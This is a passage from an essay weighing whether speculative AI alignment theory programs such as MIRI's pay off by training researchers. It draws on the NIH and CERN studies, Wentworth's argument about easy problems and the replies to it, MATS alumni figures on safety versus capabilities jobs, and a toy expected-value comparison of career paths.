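The adjustment can't remove differences that the interviewers noticed but nobody wrote down. Azoulay and colleagues reply that unstructured interviews usually add little to a written record. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants it had rejected after interviews, and those students did about as well as the others. This makes hidden selection less likely to explain the whole result. Azoulay and colleagues also found that men who stayed for three years published 106% more than non-attendees, while those who stayed for two published only 49% more. Hidden selection is a bigger problem for this finding, because by the end of the second year supervisors knew very well whom they wanted to keep.

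### How far this applies to alignment theory

The NIH result supports the view that a few intense years among excellent researchers can change a career. But the NIH taught medical research to people who then did medical research, so the result is better evidence for training people in the work they will later do, as an interpretability team does, than for training them in theory and hoping they move to other work. The trainees also kept the NIH's style of research, which combined laboratory science with the study of disease, for the rest of their careers. If training in agent foundations has as lasting an effect, its alumni will tend to keep asking the questions they learned to ask there. That could help an evaluations team that needs someone to question its assumptions, but it also makes the alumni less likely to join such a team.

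CERN's trainees have supervisors, publish their work, and learn software and methods that companies also use, advantages that MIRI's researchers mostly lacked. A bank hiring one of these trainees can look at the published work to see roughly what that person can do. MIRI's unpublished research gave employers little such evidence. CERN's trainees also work in collaborations of up to several thousand people. Agent foundations researchers have mostly worked alone or in very small groups, so they would have had little chance to practise the second most popular skill in CERN's survey.

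The two groups also differ greatly in size. With 36,800 trainees, economists could in principle measure even a small average effect if they had a proper comparison group, but agent foundations has had perhaps a few dozen full-time researchers. Its short programs would suit a study like the NIH one better. MIRI and CFAR turned away more than 100 applicants for their 2018 summer program, and if the applications still exist, somebody could trace the participants and the rejected applicants and compare them.

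Such a study would need a measure of success other than salary, which is a poor measure for safety work. The collider analysis counts a physicist's move to a better-paid job in finance as a benefit, assuming that higher pay reflects more valuable work. The same method would count a theorist's move from alignment to trading shares as a benefit of the program, and a move to a lower-paid job testing AI models for a government as a loss.

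## Whether leaving speculative research counts as a gain

Any measure of success for safety careers depends on a view about which work makes AI safer. Defenders of the training claim usually assume that a theorist who moves into interpretability, evaluations or governance is a gain. Some researchers think many of these moves are losses, because the problems that matter most are theoretical and already have too few people working on them.

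### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth, a theorist who studies natural abstractions, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most safety researchers are like the drunk in an old joke. The drunk lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees from an average university, who each join a program like MATS or get a short grant. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows, even if the cameras and other sensors that people rely on give a false picture. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. A few months later, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob has some small results. Wentworth doesn't think they help with any real obstacle to alignment,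 but Bob feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders keep supporting him because they can see that he has produced something, whereas his effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure.

If people leave hard problems more often than easy ones, the field gradually shifts toward easy ones. In an invented example, 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and two years later five are still working on the hard problems and 40 on the easy ones. This shift would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to study, which Wentworth accepts is possible. He assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers to other essays for the argument, so he explains how a field could go wrong without showing that alignment research has.

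A defender of these programs would count Alice as a successful alumna because she took a good understanding of alignment into governance. Wentworth thinks careers like hers are how the field ends up full of Bobs. But he also thinks she was right that she had no way forward, so theory lost very little when she left. Theory loses a lot from a departure only if the person was making progress or would have with more time.

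He thinks newcomers also drift towards easy problems of their own accord. His example is Carol, who works on the same problem as Alice and realises that false sensor readings can hide a failure completely. She wonders briefly whether anyone could manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by arguing that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. One reader doubted that this happens much, because people in the field tend to admire anyone who points out a new difficulty.

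### Hiring physicists instead

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which he says bring in fairly ordinary science undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't insist on the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments he said that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they are more likely to notice that a hard problem resembles one they have seen before and borrow its tools. He wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field, and thought the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, were a good example.

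Wentworth's experience counts against the claim that speculative programs pay off by training researchers, even if nobody leaves theory. He has tried to train people to work on the hard problems, and he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also thinks motivated people could do most of that study on their own. If he is right, a speculative program should hire people who already have the skills and try to keep them.

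Another researcher in the discussion thought patience mattered more than a physicist's training, and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. That would be a reason to pay theorists for a long time. But as someone replied, funders would struggle to decide whom to support, because a patient genius and a person who is stuck would both have no results.

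### What other researchers replied

Ryan Kidd of MATS disputed Wentworth's description of recruits. He said that only about 20% of scholars in MATS's last four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups supplied fewer applicants than personal recommendations, social media posts, an introductory course or either of two websites. This weakens Wentworth's account of where the field's people come from, though experienced professionals could choose easy problems too.

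Thomas Kwa was a researcher at MIRI in 2022 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, so he has made the kind of move in dispute. He argued that theorists don't agree on what the hard problems are. The lists Wentworth cited all differ, and Christiano once wrote down 27 disagreements with one of Yudkowsky's lists. Most theorists must therefore be at least partly wrong, and one who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. Kwa guessed that this had historically been as big a problem as researchers choosing easy work. If so, some researchers should have left theory sooner.

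Leo Gao, another AI researcher, compared Wentworth with the language experts who insisted that neural networks were learning only the surface of language. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model that could write a passable story about unicorns, and it was unclear then whether the model was a step towards general intelligence or a toy. Gao thinks interpretability may be at a similar stage. Wentworth replied that even the most popular alignment work is bad, not just the average work, but he made an exception for interpretability. He said it would plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. So even he doesn't think a theorist who moves into interpretability is wasting their time in principle, only that the work is too slow.

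Vanessa Kosoy, who still does theory, liked the essay but had misgivings about its tone. She thinks the broad goals of agent foundations are necessary for any serious approach to alignment, and that MIRI made real progress but was too insular and paid too little attention to earlier research. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this type was hopeless. If she is right, some theorists may have left because of MIRI's pessimism rather than because their own work had failed.

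Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into what he called an "alignment culture war". He first replied with a parody about a physicist-turned-researcher who writes provocative dismissals instead of careful criticism because he can do so from an armchair. In a longer response, he defended several kinds of work that Wentworth's essay would presumably count as easy. He was excited by a method for finding concepts inside neural networks, and thought research on debate, Bob's subject, was vitally important. He also thought alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influence policy much more than long essays on alignment.

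Gietelink Oldenziel thinks mathematical research is neglected and possibly crucial, but he sees many possible futures where it fails or comes too late while more ordinary methods succeed. If theory succeeds, he expects it to do so by engaging with ordinary work on real systems. On his view, someone who takes an idea from theory to an experiment may be doing what theory needs to succeed.

Others in the same discussion agreed with Wentworth that the field keeps ignoring known obstacles. One participant was frustrated with alignment research in general but grateful to the people working on governance, policy and lobbying. So even people who think the hard problems are being neglected can see Alice's move to governance as a gain and Bob's decision to stay in technical research as bad.

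The disagreement was most practical when a physics doctoral student, the sort of person Wentworth wanted, asked what to do next. The student's only idea was to apply to MATS, which seemed likely to end in easy research. Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI theorist, agreed. He thought MATS would use up motivation that could go into real research and would put the student among people who expected easy work. Kidd runs MATS, the best-known short alternative to a speculative program, and thought mentors and critical colleagues would help a new researcher a lot. But he agreed that scholars shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and he wanted some of them to have a year or two to explore without a six-month deadline. Speculative programs offer something close to that.

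### The argument since then

Readers who reviewed the essay about a year later still disagreed. Kwa rated it harmful on balance, partly because the field, including many approaches to agent foundations, was growing every year. Another reviewer found its account of recruitment and easy problems insightful, but thought people could do excellent alignment research by following their own curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

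Some evidence from 2026 fits Wentworth's prediction. In January, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that evaluations made up about 27% of MATS's current program and interpretability 26%. About 12% went to "agency", which includes agent foundations along with research on cooperation between AI systems and on whether AI systems have minds. Kidd said the last 10 to 20 years seemed to show that theory alone was not enough to improve safety, though he added that he could be wrong. MATS chooses its mentors mainly by consulting 20 to 40 leading researchers and heads of organisations. If most of them do empirical work, they may favour people like themselves, as Wentworth would expect, or they may be right about which work is better.

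Other evidence suggests that theory can survive. The newer theory conferences and fellowships, like AFFINE's seminar, are the separate venues that Wentworth recommended, and they give theorists without quick results somewhere to go. It is unclear whether their participants will still be working on hard problems in five years.

### When trained people join AI companies

People who disagree about theory may still share the worry that training programs supply AI companies with staff who make AI more powerful, which safety researchers call capabilities work. A theorist who learns machine learning to do safety experiments can also use it to build stronger models, and the companies pay well.

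A minority of trainees seem to end up in capabilities work, judging by the available figures. Kidd has said that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1, and MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% work on capabilities, or roughly 45 of the 446 fellows MATS has had. In its 2024 survey, one person out of 72 did (1.4%). The difference may come from who answered the survey, people changing jobs since, or a wider definition of capabilities work.

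Clay estimates that about 4.5% of alumni of nine fellowships, or around 30 people, work at the leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. His sample includes governance fellowships, whose alumni are presumably less likely to build models. According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, most alumni who work in safety are at nonprofits.

The two kinds of job overlap. One alumnus told MATS that they work on alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and pretraining is the long first stage that gives a language model most of its abilities. Kidd goes further and says that all safety work is capabilities work. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers intended it partly as a safety method, but it also made language models much more useful, which encouraged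 companies to build bigger ones. Kidd is unsure whether it did more harm than good, though he thinks somebody else would soon have developed it anyway.

### Why a small field might come out ahead

MATS gave its main answer to this worry in May 2023, when it said it thought one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten additional capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers do work that hardly affects risk and because safety has more easy discoveries left. Kidd later said one safety researcher might offset about 100 capabilities researchers, though he thought ten was also reasonable. Safety is still a small field, with 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff by Kidd's estimate.

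One defender of MATS imagines a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program that adds 500 people to each group. Capabilities research would grow by 5% and safety research by 50%, taking the ratio between them from 10:1 to 7:1. If the ratio is what matters, the program would have helped even though half its alumni went into capabilities research. But the 500 extra capabilities researchers would count as a harm if what matters is how soon dangerous AI arrives.

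With MATS's ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, the program does more harm than good only if one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The 2023 estimate puts that harm at a fifth to a tenth of the good, so it would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 to 80. That margin is comfortable, but it assumes that the eight safety researchers do some good. A critic replied that methods for making today's models behave could speed up the release of those models yet fail on much more powerful systems. Anyone who believes this will count some of the eight safety researchers as doing harm.

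MATS also argued that most of its scholars would have gone into AI or machine learning anyway, since they were mostly graduate students in technical subjects. It pays them much less than they could earn in an industry internship, which should put off people who mainly want a well-paid job in AI. That defence may not work for agent foundations. If a pure mathematician who would never have worked in machine learning joins a speculative program and ends up pretraining models, the program has added a researcher to capabilities work.

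There is no sign that speculative researchers have often moved into capabilities work. None of the nine MIRI researchers from 2016 who can be traced did so. But MIRI itself had plans to build AI. A commenter on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, argued that a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 would have supported a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. So a theorist could, in principle, have added to the danger without joining a company.

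### Safety teams inside the companies

Researchers who join a company's safety team aren't counted as capabilities researchers in these figures, but some people regard those moves as a loss too. Someone at Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the forum where Wentworth's essay appeared, guessed that more than half of the field's talent now works at the leading AI companies. The companies have strong incentives to believe that alignment is manageable and that they are on track to build superintelligence safely, and this person thinks their views spread through the rest of the field. Wentworth makes a similar point with an invented company head called Sam, who consults two safety thinkers and adopts a version of the theory that allows him to race ahead.

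Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has described Anthropic as having hired many experienced safety researchers. When a critic of METR's hiring named 14 of its staff who had been around AI safety for years, she replied that most of them had never held a full-time job in technical safety research. For comparison, she listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years of such experience, and expected to be wrong about only two or so. The list included Hubinger and Leike, whose moves defenders of speculative research would count as successes.

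Most of those researchers still do safety work, so the loss is to other organisations, which already have trouble finding senior people. They may also do better work inside a company, where they can use its strongest models. Kidd thinks that depends on the subject. He says interpretability researchers can do excellent work on freely available models, because these are now about as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. He sees a better case for using the newest models in research on whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. So a theorist who moves into interpretability has less need to join a company than one who moves into that kind of oversight research.

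### One career under three views

A researcher might spend three years on agent foundations, then four on interpretability at an AI company, then three helping a government write rules for testing AI models.

| View | Agent foundations (3 years) | Interpretability at a company (4 years) | Government (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory is essential | The useful part | Mostly a loss | Useful if it buys theorists time |
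| Empirical work is enough | A delay, apart from anything it taught | The useful part | Useful if the rules rest on good tests |
| Policy matters most | A delay, apart from a better grasp of the danger | Mixed, since it produces evidence but also helps a company | The useful part |

The training claim matters little to people who hold the first view, because they think most of the jobs it counts as successes are less important. They should fund theory for its results. People who hold the second view would value the researcher's later career but see little reason for a funder to have started it with theory. One critic of Wentworth called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment with real models, so he would count the three years of theory as the loss.

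MIRI now holds something close to the third view, and Kidd holds part of it. He thinks governments will have to stop companies racing each other but will need technical research to do it, because demonstrations of dangerous behaviour persuade policymakers and good tests can be written into law. He also says MATS's advisers have tended to rate governance research relatively low, perhaps because it is harder to do well. So a move into policy isn't automatically a gain, even if policy matters most.

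Many funders are unsure which view is right. Suppose one gives theory a 30% chance of being what matters, empirical work 40% and policy 30%, and counts a year as worth 1 if it goes to the right kind of work and 0 otherwise. The career in the table is then worth

0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.4,

while ten years of empirical work are worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Moving around is no advantage in itself.

It becomes a large advantage if people find out along the way which view is right. Someone who starts in theory, learns the answer after three years and spends the other seven on the right work scores 0.3 × 3 + 7 = 7.9, while someone who does the same from empirical work scores 0.4 × 3 + 7 = 8.2. Theory would be the better place to start if theorists learned the answer more than about five months sooner. That is a small lead, and Critch's claim that agent foundations is the best area for questioning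 assumptions would make it plausible. MIRI's history is less encouraging, since its leaders didn't turn the institute to policy until ten years after they published the technical agenda.
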